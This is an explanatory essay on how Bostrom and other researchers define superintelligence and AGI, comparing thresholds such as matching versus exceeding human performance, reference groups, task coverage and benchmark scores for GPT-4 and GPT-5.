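# Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and whether AGI must match or exceed human performance

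## The terms and the question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system competent across a wide range of cognitive tasks, rather than only at chess or translation. Superintelligence is a stronger notion, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field of interest. Researchers agree fairly well on what superintelligence means, but much less on where AGI begins. Some apply "AGI" to a system that does about as well as people do, while others reserve it for one that does better.

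Bostrom's definition covers only superintelligence, but some writers apply it to AGI. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the future of war from Marine Corps University Press, treats the two terms as synonyms and gives them a single definition that closely follows Bostrom's wording and cites his book. Yet Zweibelson also expects humanity to enter "AGI territory" soon after an AI writes one doctoral dissertation that can compete with human ones. That is a much lower standard, because a competitive dissertation puts a machine level with a doctoral student in one kind of work, while Bostrom's definition requires it to far outperform people in nearly every field. Zweibelson also quotes a warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about "artificial superintelligence" and inserts "[AGI]" after the phrase, so readers could take the warning to cover AI that meets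 only the lower standard.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, complains that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or else something about souls and consciousness. His complaint appears in Musser's Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, published two weeks after OpenAI suggested, in September 2026, that AGI might have arrived. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) keeps the terms apart. It gives them separate entries in a list of important kinds of AI, defining superintelligence in Bostrom's words and AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult.

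### Five choices in any threshold

A definition that compares a machine with people can set a matching threshold, which a system meets by doing at least as well as they do, or an exceeding threshold, which it meets only by doing better. The choice between those two words settles less than one might think. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort each side gets. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind proposal for grading AI systems by level, ask in addition what proportion of the tasks a system must master and whether the humans may use tools. Add the size of the margin, and anyone who writes a threshold definition has five things to decide, openly or by default:

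1. which tasks count;
2. what share of them the system must pass;
3. which humans supply the comparison (the human reference);
4. by what margin the system must do well;
5. how much time, what tools and what cost each side may have.

Suppose accounting consists of 100 tasks, and an AI system does at least as well as the median accountant on 85 of them, including 70 on which it does better. It does at least as well as a top accountant on 30, including 20 on which it does better. Has it reached human level in accounting?

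That depends first on the list of tasks. If ten of the hundred need a body, like counting stock in a client's warehouse, and the system fails all ten, removing them raises its score against the median accountant from 85% to 94%. Real definitions differ on which tasks to include. Morris and colleagues hold that physical skills add to a system's generality but are not a requirement for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out physical skills, and they test basic abilities such as memory and reasoning rather than specialised professional know-how, so their test would leave out much of accounting.

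The result also depends on what share of tasks the system must pass. If "most tasks" is enough, it passes whether or not the warehouse is counted, but if the bar is nine in ten, it passes only when the warehouse is left out. Morris and colleagues decline to name a figure. They expect the right one to be very high but short of 100%, because individual people also have gaps and nobody denies that people are generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues set the figure at 100%, defining AGI as a perfect score on their battery of tests.

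The choice of human reference matters more than either. If the system is compared with the top accountant instead of the median one, its score falls from 85 to 30, too low even for the "most tasks" rule. If it is compared with the median adult, who has never closed a set of books, it passes nearly everything, but ordinary tax software might too. To avoid such an easy comparison, Morris and colleagues rank a system only against adults who have the relevant skill. For instance, they compare a machine's English prose with that of people literate and fluent in English.

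The system meets the "at least as well" threshold on 85 tasks and the "better" threshold on 70. The remaining 15 of the 85 are ties, which mostly come from work that can be done perfectly, such as adding up a column, where a machine can't improve on a correct answer. Exact ties are rare where quality varies finely, as in tax planning, so the two thresholds give nearly the same result there. If the definition requires the system to be *far* better than the median accountant, as Bostrom's "greatly" does, the system might pass on only a handful of tasks.

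Finally, the comparison depends on the conditions. The scores above assume an accountant with standard software and one working day per task. If the accountant had a week and an AI assistant, the system's score of 85 could drop below 50. If the scores stayed the same but the system cost five times the accountant's fee, it would pass a test of ability but fail one that also required low cost. Morris and colleagues leave the choice of tools to be decided for each task. For self-driving cars, they suggest judging safety against a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, because that driver is the realistic alternative.

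The accounting system stayed the same throughout, and only the questions changed. The example also shows why "match or exceed?" is a poor question on its own. Matching the top accountant (30 tasks) is much harder than exceeding the median one (70 tasks). So someone who says AGI must exceed humans may be setting a lower bar than someone who says it need only match them, and nobody can tell whose bar is lower until both say which humans they mean.

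In a similar exercise, Aguilera Briones used published definitions to test the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held up under definitions that measure task performance. It failed under definitions based on human psychological tests, on how efficiently a system learns new skills, or on where a system falls in an ordered scheme of capabilities. The result was inconclusive under economic definitions, for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the exact tally deserves little weight. The split is less surprising given that the definitions measure different quantities.

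*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" is a sociological comparison rather than a definition, because the phrase has no agreed distribution of tasks, no agreed way of combining abilities into one score, and no fixed budget of resources. This seems right about the phrase on its own, but researchers can still try to fill the gaps by decision. Hendrycks and colleagues specify their tasks, give each of ten broad abilities a weight of 10%, and name a human reference. They concede that other weights would be reasonable and that their results depend on the ones they picked. Their threshold is therefore a convention, like the pass mark of an exam, but it can still be clear enough to use.

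### Generality and performance level

Much of the confusion between AGI and superintelligence comes from treating generality and performance level as one scale. Generality is how many kinds of task a system can do, and performance level is how well it does them compared with a stated human reference. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than any person but can do nothing else, so it is superhuman and narrow. Musser describes the first large language models, by contrast, as barely articulate and yet general.

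Morris and colleagues arrange the two scales as a grid. They put the chess engine Stockfish and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold in the superhuman, narrow cell. A calculator would also fit there, but they class it as "No AI". They rate the ChatGPT of 2023 as general and "Emerging", the lowest level that counts as AI, which means equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better. At the time it wrote short essays and simple code about as well as a typical skilled adult but did worse at most other things. The highest general level, "Artificial Superintelligence", is for a system that outperforms every human across a wide range of tasks.

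People can disagree about the level of performance even in a single narrow skill. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, among systems that ostensibly outperform all humans at their task. Morris and colleagues place it one level lower, among systems at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Since there is room for disagreement about chess, which has fixed rules and official ratings, there will be more about the whole of human cognition.

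Breadth also comes in degrees, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives it a separate scale. A system low on the scale has mastered a family of closely related tasks, such as board games. A system higher up handles several domains that require different abilities, such as language and logic. The next level covers most human cognitive domains, and the top level covers all of them.

People who look only at breadth can reasonably say that AGI already exists. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig said so in a 2023 essay, because language models could by then do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but reply that a performance level is needed too, because a model that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong is not yet general in a useful sense.

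Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a *target* level of performance, so one has to fix a level before measuring breadth. Musser describes level and generality as independent, which is good enough for telling a calculator from a chatbot, but under this definition a system's generality depends on the level chosen. The imaginary accountant is competent across 85 tasks if the target is the median professional, but only 30 if it is the best professional. A dispute about how well an AGI must perform is therefore partly a dispute about how general today's systems are.

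### Where the terms came from

The superhuman idea is the older one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition settles four of the five choices, each at or near the strictest setting: all intellectual activities, every one of them, the cleverest human, and a wide margin. It leaves out time, tools and cost. Good set the bar this high because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at everything could design better machines than itself. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Yudkowsky later quoted Good's paragraph on this at the start of a long essay on the economics of such an explosion.

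The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared three decades later, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote in 1997 for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. Most of the paper concerns arms races between countries with self-replicating factories. Its section on AI describes advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. This first definition therefore covered both systems that match the brain's complexity and speed and systems that exceed them.

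Gubrud doubted that there was much difference between matching human intelligence and exceeding it. A computer that reasoned as well as a person would not tire, would have instant access to databases and fast arithmetic, and could be copied without another twenty years of schooling. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability", he wrote. He also thought that real systems would develop in uneven and unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence.

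The phrase did not spread from there. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that "in 2002 or so" he and fellow researcher Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities "at the human level and beyond". Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use only years later. Morris and colleagues date the revival to 2001, a small difference that probably reflects people's memories of an email exchange.

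Goertzel had reasons to avoid "strong AI", the rival label that the futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured. It implied that everyone else's AI was weak, which was insulting and, for Deep Blue, implausible. Philosophers also already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, but the word "general" stressed breadth, and he later published a formal definition of generality that keeps it distinct from degree of intelligence. He told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". He and the other pioneers fully expected AGI to grow into superintelligence, which may help to explain why people have since conflated the two terms, because those who think superintelligence will quickly follow AGI have little reason to distinguish them.

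### The views and the points of dispute

There are three current views on where AGI begins. On the first, a system need only match people, and the argument is mostly about which people. On the second, it must outperform them. OpenAI's charter, for example, describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The third view judges a system by something other than human performance, such as how efficiently it learns or how much it changes the world. Four substantive questions underlie these differences in wording. Machines are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and it is unclear whether matching and exceeding human performance are still distinct thresholds for such machines. People also disagree about how large the step is from human level to superintelligence, how far changing the threshold moves the forecast dates, and whether an AI catastrophe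 would require a superintelligent system.

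## What Bostrom's definition of superintelligence says

Bostrom has defined superintelligence several times, in different words. The earliest definition covered here is from *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), a paper he revised and published in 1998. Another is from *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay with the same title as his 2014 book. The book gives two more. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes the better-known one, from chapter 2, and *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), a lecture critical of the book, quotes the one from chapter 3.

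| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| 1998 paper | "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" |
| 2009 essay | "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain" |
| 2014 book, chapter 2 | "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" |
| 2014 book, chapter 3 | "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains" |

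Some of the differences between the 1998 definition and the one in chapter 2 hardly matter. "Practically every field" and "virtually all domains" both mean nearly all, with room for a few exceptions. "Of interest" is new. Bostrom doesn't say whose interest he means, but he later says he is concerned with complex cognitive tasks that are relevant to people. So a machine's performance on tasks nobody cares about presumably doesn't affect whether it counts as superintelligent.

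The change from "smarter" to "cognitive performance" matters more, because performance is a result rather than a trait, and a system can get excellent results without being cleverer than a person. It might think faster, or consist of many ordinary minds working together. The book later counts both as superintelligence.

The 1998 paper listed scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills as things a superintelligence must be better at. By 2014 Bostrom had also dropped this list, and he no longer required wisdom, which he describes as the ability to get the important things approximately right. He imagines a large, efficient organisation that can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but neglects precautions against threats to its survival and collapses after a short burst of growth. He would still call it a superintelligence if it were capable enough.

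That example would not have fit in 1998, when Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community, partly because they are not intellects and partly because one brain can do many things better than they can. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The 2014 book allows an organisation to qualify in principle, but no existing one does, because a collective has to perform far better than anything that exists now, including today's organisations.

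### "The best human brains" and "humans"

The largest change appears to be from "the best human brains" to "humans". A machine exactly as good as the best chemist at chemistry, the best barrister at law, and so on through every field would far exceed a typical person in virtually all of them, since most people know little chemistry or law. But it would only tie with the best person in each field. So it is a superintelligence if "humans" means typical humans, but not if it means the best. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider much the same case. They think a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of artificial superintelligence (ASI), although their own standard for ASI is higher.

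Bostrom almost certainly still meant the best human minds. In the paragraph after the definition, he describes an "engineering superintelligence" as one that vastly outperforms the best current human minds in engineering. Chapter 3 makes the same comparison for superintelligence in general. An endnote calls the definition very similar to Good's, which required a machine to surpass any man "however clever". The standard therefore did not drop between 1998 and 2014, although the sentence that people quote no longer states it.

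Shortened versions of the definition lose more of its meaning. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote it in full, but at the start of their paper they describe superintelligent systems as ones that people assume to "exceed human intelligence in virtually all domains of interest". This version omits "greatly" and "best", so it comes close to OpenAI's description of AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. A reader who saw only the short version would have trouble distinguishing superintelligence from AGI.

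### What the definition rules out and leaves open

Bostrom gives the chess program Deep Fritz as an example of a system that is not a superintelligence. It outperforms humans, but only at chess, and his definition requires this in "virtually all domains". He qualifies the term with the domain for such systems, as in "engineering superintelligence", and reserves "superintelligence" alone for systems with a superhuman level of *general* intelligence. An artificial superintelligence in his sense would therefore pass almost any AGI threshold that compares a machine with individual people.

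Bostrom's definition does not specify how a superintelligence works. It need not be artificial, so "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) is a narrower term. The 1998 paper mentions a digital computer, a network of computers and cultured brain tissue as possibilities. The book considers AI alongside whole brain emulation (scanning a brain and running it as software), genetic selection for intelligence, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. Bostrom expects AI to reach superintelligence first and thinks biological enhancement would produce relatively weak forms at best.

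He also takes no position on whether a superintelligence would be conscious. Consciousness might matter a great deal for moral questions, such as how people ought to treat a superintelligence, but the book is mainly about what would lead to superintelligence and what would happen afterwards. Bostrom thinks he can discuss both without settling the metaphysics of mind. For example, a system that designs better weapons than any engineer would have the same effect on a war whether or not it was conscious.

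### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Chapter 3 distinguishes three forms:

- A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects, and its overall performance across many very general domains far exceeds that of any current cognitive system.
- A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

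*Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, uses baking to explain the underlying idea. A better baker might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes.

Bostrom uses "much faster" to mean faster by multiple orders of magnitude. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation on fast hardware. An emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. One running at a million times human speed could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

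A speed superintelligence need not be cleverer than a person. An emulation of an ordinary adult counts if it runs fast enough. Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Speed superintelligence*, makes this plainer by using "a typical human mind" where Bostrom has "a human intellect". Whether a machine matches people or far exceeds them can therefore depend on how much time the task allows. In an exam with no time limit, the emulation would do about as well as the person whose brain it copies. If it ran at 10,000 times human speed, a one-hour exam would give it the equivalent of more than a year to think.

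A fast but ordinary mind fits Bostrom's definition of speed superintelligence, but it fits his general definition only if extra time makes up for talent in nearly every field, which is uncertain. An ordinary person with thousands of years to spare might still never find a proof that a great mathematician finds in ten. Bostrom partly concedes this. He thinks quality superintelligence would in some vague sense be the most capable form, because it could solve problems that are, for practical purposes, beyond the direct reach of speed or collective superintelligence.

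Wilks goes further and argues that speed alone can't be enough, because very fast calculators have existed for decades and no one considers them intelligent. But a calculator can't do all that a human intellect can do, so it isn't a counterexample. His better example is a superfast-thinking diplomat, who he suspects would not be a great success. Other people set the pace of a negotiation, so the diplomat could not finish it much sooner. But at 10,000 times human speed, a one-second pause would give the diplomat the equivalent of nearly three hours to prepare the next sentence, which should help.

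Bostrom sets a demanding standard for collective superintelligence. A 50% increase in world population would fall far short of it. He imagines a planet called MegaEarth, with present-day communication technology and a million times as many people as Earth. If at least one in every 10 billion people is a scientist of Einstein's calibre, MegaEarth would have at least 700,000 such scientists alive at once, and its civilisation would be a collective superintelligence.

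This assumes that the number of discoveries grows roughly in proportion to the number of discoverers. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* disputed this, reporting that, based on four lists of significant advances, output per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. A count posted in a comment thread is weak evidence, but on either account, adding minds might increase discoveries by much less than the increase in headcount. The reading-group post also notes that some tasks don't divide well. Someone thinking ten times as fast could find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit quicker than one.

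Quality superintelligence is the hardest form to picture, because nobody has met a mind above the human range. Bostrom says its intelligence would exceed ours by at least as much as ours exceeds that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. He also points to people with congenital amusia, who can't recognise simple tunes but function normally in most other ways. Such cases suggest that some human talents depend on specialised brain circuits, and that there may therefore be talents no human has. He thinks people would become superintelligent if they gained a new talent that helped them as much as complex language does.

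Bostrom regards the three forms of superintelligence as equivalent in one practical respect, because any of them could in time develop the technology to create the others. Wilks finds this odd because, he says, the quality of AI improved through better theories and algorithms and greater capacity, not through faster processors alone. That seems true of processors, but Bostrom's claim is about minds, and a fast mind that can do everything a human researcher can do could use its time to look for better algorithms.

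### The levels on Bostrom's graph

Chapter 4 has a graph of a machine's intellectual capability over time. It marks three levels, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite as evidence that Bostrom places humans and machines on roughly one scale. The lowest is the *human baseline*, the capability of a representative adult with the information sources and technological aids available in developed countries. The next is the *civilisation baseline*, the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. The highest is *strong superintelligence*, a level vastly greater than the civilisation baseline.

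In Bostrom's terms, the takeoff begins when a machine reaches the human baseline and ends when it reaches strong superintelligence. The crossover, after which the machine mainly drives its own improvement, may occur between those two points.

The definition's threshold differs from all of these lines and falls somewhere in the wide range between the human baseline and strong superintelligence. The human baseline is too low because it concerns a representative adult, and a superintelligence has to far outperform the best minds. Strong superintelligence is too high because a machine could far outperform every individual and still fall short of all humanity combined.

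Bostrom sometimes calls systems in the lower part of this range "weakly superintelligent". Wilks quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines enlarging a system like Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, until it holds the contents of the Library of Congress. Bostrom says this system would know much more than any person, think vastly faster, and be at least weakly superintelligent. Wilks replies that Watson did not understand the texts it searched. Knowledge and speed also don't guarantee the breadth that Bostrom's own definition requires. Genewein and colleagues note that current language models can take in several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet, but they describe these models as superhuman in many respects and "not yet general enough" even for AGI.

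Bostrom describes a separate, lower threshold in the opening chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he writes of machines "matching humans in general intelligence". Such machines would have common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. In discussing expert forecasts in the same chapter, he uses the term "human-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined in the surveys he cites as able to carry out most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". Machines could meet either threshold by matching humans, without exceeding them. Bostrom compares the human level to a railway station that the train will probably pass without stopping, with superhuman intelligence as the next stop a short distance down the line.

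That comparison makes sense only if human-level intelligence and superintelligence are separate stations. A definition of AGI based on Bostrom's book should therefore start from his account of human-level intelligence. Zweibelson, who cites the book but defines AGI and superintelligence the same way, took the wrong threshold from it.

### How much is "greatly"?

Bostrom never quantifies "greatly". He calls the chapter 3 wording "still quite vague" and trusts readers to interpret "much faster" sensibly. In a 2026 paper, he declines to define either AGI or superintelligence precisely. Other researchers have tried to be more exact.

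Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, grades a machine's performance within a single domain on a scale of five steps:

1. *Subhuman*: worse than most humans.
2. *Par-human*: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others.
3. *Weakly superhuman*: better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time.
4. *Strongly superhuman*: better than all humans by a significant margin.
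5. *Optimal*: impossible to improve on.

Yudkowsky defines a superintelligence as strongly superhuman, or else optimal, in every cognitive domain. Including "optimal" avoids a small problem in Bostrom's wording. A careful adult can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can greatly exceed people at it. A machine that plays perfectly still meets Yudkowsky's standard for the game, but Bostrom has to treat the game as one of the exceptions allowed by "virtually all" in his definition.

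"A significant margin" is no more exact than "greatly", but Yudkowsky adds two tests for recognising such a margin. First, people should not be able to predict the direction of a superintelligence's errors. It might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in the Sun, but nobody should be able to say that it will guess 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are light, since it would already have allowed for that. Second, if a person can see a better way for the machine to reach its goal than the plan it is following, that is evidence that it isn't superintelligent. The first test applies to human groups as well as individuals, so it is stricter than requiring the machine to beat the best single expert.

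Genewein and colleagues explicitly measure superintelligence against groups of people. They define AGI as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as one that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Their example of such a collective is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

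A rough calculation shows how far this is above the lower end of Bostrom's range. Suppose the group has 20,000 members who each work 2,000 hours a year, for a total of 400 million hours over ten years. An emulation of a first-rate mind running at 10,000 times human speed, which Bostrom would certainly call a superintelligence, would need between four and five years to work that many hours, even without rest. The DeepMind report allows about one year. One emulation would therefore be too slow, but five copies might finish in time if they could divide the work, since the report counts a collective of many instances as a single ASI.

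The comparison uses 2010 technology because people keep acquiring better tools, which would otherwise keep raising the threshold for machines. Genewein and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which people may use anything they can invent. People could then match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. A group with 2010 technology and ten years could not do that.

Bostrom fixes his baselines at about 2014 for similar reasons. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, and he remarks that present-day humanity might approach superintelligence measured against a Pleistocene baseline. The drawback of a fixed date is that scientists in 2026 can use AI tools that the experts of 2010 lacked, so a machine could pass the test by a wide margin but have a much smaller lead over the people working alongside it.

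Genewein and colleagues consider an alternative that doesn't depend on dates, which defines ASI as a system that performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. They call this the "human obsolescence" definition and reject it for two reasons. First, it might set a much higher bar than their own definition, because people with AI tools could keep contributing to the work of systems that are already far superhuman. Second, they think it encourages the mistaken idea that people would be obsolete. Even if people had no more thinking to add, they would still be needed to use the system for things that people find worthwhile. The second reason seems to be an objection to the name, since the test itself concerns only whether people can add to the cognitive work. It would be a reasonable definition for anyone who wants to know when that contribution ends.

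### Whether Bostrom needs a definition of intelligence

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, made a more basic complaint in a review of the book, which was that Bostrom defines superintelligence without defining intelligence. He contrasts this with machine tools, where engineers can speak of superhuman precision because they measure precision by tolerance, meaning how far a part may deviate from its intended size. Lawrence argues that, without a comparable measure of intelligence, the book often combines different facets of intelligence into worst cases. He proposes defining intelligence as the use of information to make decisions that save energy in pursuit of a given task.

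Bostrom's definition compares performance domain by domain, so it needs no overall measure. If a decathlete wins all ten events, we know who did best without defining athleticism or defending the scoring table. Likewise, a machine far ahead of the best people in every domain comes out ahead whatever weight each domain gets. The definition requires this only in "virtually all" domains, so the machine could be behind in a few, but these could reverse the result only under a scoring rule that gave them enormous weight.

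Bostrom also loosely indicates what he means by intelligence. In the 2009 essay, he describes it as the full range of cognitive capacities, including creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book learning. In an endnote in the 2014 book, he compares his definition of superintelligence with Shane Legg's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

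Lawrence separately argues that such a machine may be impossible. Computers exchange gigabits per second and people exchange only bits, so people can think far more than they can tell one another. He believes that human intelligence developed through the need to model other minds under this constraint. A machine without the constraint might never equal people in emotional intelligence, and so could not outperform them at everything. In response to a later form of this argument, Genewein and colleagues say that models trained on human data seem able to reason with human abstractions, at least to some degree, but they leave open whether that is enough. If Lawrence is right, machines may never fully meet Bostrom's definition, but the definition would still be clear.

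His complaint applies more strongly to the graph in chapter 4. The graph's vertical axis needs a single quantity, but when a machine is ahead of people in some domains and behind in others, its position depends on how the domains are weighted, as it does in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any such weighting is arbitrary. Bostrom presents the graph as a simplification. But the takeoff begins at the human baseline, where a machine may well still be behind people in many domains, and the decathlon reply doesn't work for an athlete who wins six events and loses four. Recognising a superintelligence may therefore be easier than saying when a machine has reached human level.

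## The view that AGI need only match humans

People are the only example of general intelligence that almost everyone accepts. If an ordinary person has it, so does a machine that can do everything that person can do. Requiring the machine to do more would be a double standard, because the same abilities would count as general intelligence in a person but not in a machine. People who hold this view already use "superintelligence" for machines that go further. If "AGI" also meant those machines, there would be two terms for them and none for machines at the human level.

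The human level also deserves a name for practical reasons, because a machine that only matched people could still change a great deal. As Gubrud noted, a machine that reasoned as well as a person would be easy to copy, so a firm with one program as competent as an accountant could have a thousand copies running the same day.

This argument doesn't settle which person the machine has to match. A ten-year-old has general intelligence, so on a strict reading a machine as able as a ten-year-old would count as AGI. The main proposals set a higher standard, mostly so that "AGI" indicates something useful, such as whether a machine could do adult work, but they use quite different adults as the standard.

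### Percentiles of skilled adults

The full grid by Morris and colleagues has six levels of performance. Their examples of general systems date from September 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | people doing small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
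| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | superintelligence, not yet achieved |

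A system's rating is the level it reaches on *most* tasks, so a Competent AGI could be superhuman at a few things. A system meets levels 2 to 4 by matching a certain rank among skilled people, and only level 5 requires it to beat everyone. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" fits most earlier definitions, including Shane Legg's, which describes a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people typically can. They place the definition in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at level 4.

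Level 2 is harder to reach than it looks, because each task has a different group of skilled adults. A system that prepares tax returns and translates Portuguese has to match both the median tax preparer and the median translator. An accountant who speaks only English would fail the second test. If the list includes many specialised tasks, nobody alive would pass most of the tests. So a Competent AGI could match people skill by skill and still have a wider range than any person. The argument from human generality supports a much weaker requirement.

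*Defining AI Agents* reports a different objection by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), that the scheme treats generality as all or nothing. The scheme has several levels of performance but only two of breadth, "narrow" and "general", so a system that handles half of all cognitive tasks has no obvious place. They proposed five levels of generality instead.

Morris and colleagues did not supply a test. They thought nobody could list every task and testers should keep adding new ones. A tester could show that a system falls short of a level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do well enough. This is a sensible way to challenge a claim of AGI, but it gives no agreed point at which testers should stop looking.

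### The median human

Genewein and colleagues set their standard for AGI at the median human level on most cognitive tasks and equate it with "Competent AGI" in the scheme above. The two standards differ because "Competent AGI" is measured against the median *skilled* adult, while the median human has no training in most specialised work.

Most people know no Polish, for example, so the median human can't translate a Polish contract into English, and a system that got one clause right would do better. To be Competent at this task, a system would have to do as well as the median person who is fluent in both languages. A system that only matched the median human would be Emerging on the table's scale, because it would be equal to an unskilled person. The two standards are similar only for things that nearly every adult practises, such as following a conversation or planning a day.

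The mismatch hardly affects the DeepMind report, which is about progress from AGI to superintelligence and needs only a large gap between the two. The report leaves out a detailed discussion of which humans and which tasks, as beyond its scope. But the mismatch matters to anyone who uses the definition to decide whether AGI has arrived, because a machine could reach the median human level well before it became Competent.

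In a third Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They chose this group because real-world tasks often need knowledge that people acquire in adulthood and through formal education. Legg and Allan Dafoe co-authored all three papers, so even the same researchers haven't settled on one group of humans for comparison.

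Burnell and colleagues would give a sample of people and the machine the same tasks, with the same instructions and access to the same tools. They would then work out what percentage of the people the machine outperforms on each of ten mental faculties, including attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition. They expect a machine that scores above the human median on all ten to do well in many real situations, but they don't name a score at which a machine becomes AGI.

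They are also cautious about the top of the scale, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability. A machine at the 99th percentile on every faculty would match almost anyone in the sample. But a thousand randomly chosen adults, for example, would probably not include a great mathematician, so a machine could beat all of them and still fall far short of Bostrom's standard for superintelligence.

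### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues chose a well-educated adult as the standard and, unlike the DeepMind researchers, produced scores. They wanted to avoid comparing a machine with a "superhuman aggregate" of everything educated people collectively know, so their test covers abilities that an individual educated person often has. This keeps it closer to the original argument than a test that uses a new group of specialists for each task.

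They took their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies most major intelligence tests given to individuals. Psychologists built the theory by giving many people many different tests and using factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together. People who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on others, so psychologists treat those tests as measures of a shared ability. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow abilities such as induction below those.

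Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory (holding and changing information briefly) | 2% | 4% |
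| Long-term memory storage (learning and keeping new information) | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval (recalling facts fluently, without inventing any) | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed on simple tasks | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

A third of the 30-point gain comes from vision and hearing, which GPT-4 did not have when it was scored. Neither model earned any points for storing new memories. Tasks in that domain, such as remembering the name of someone met yesterday or the plot of a film seen last weekend, are easy for people.

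These scores date from October 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. In August 2026, the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, mainly because models would have to stop inventing facts and start learning continually.

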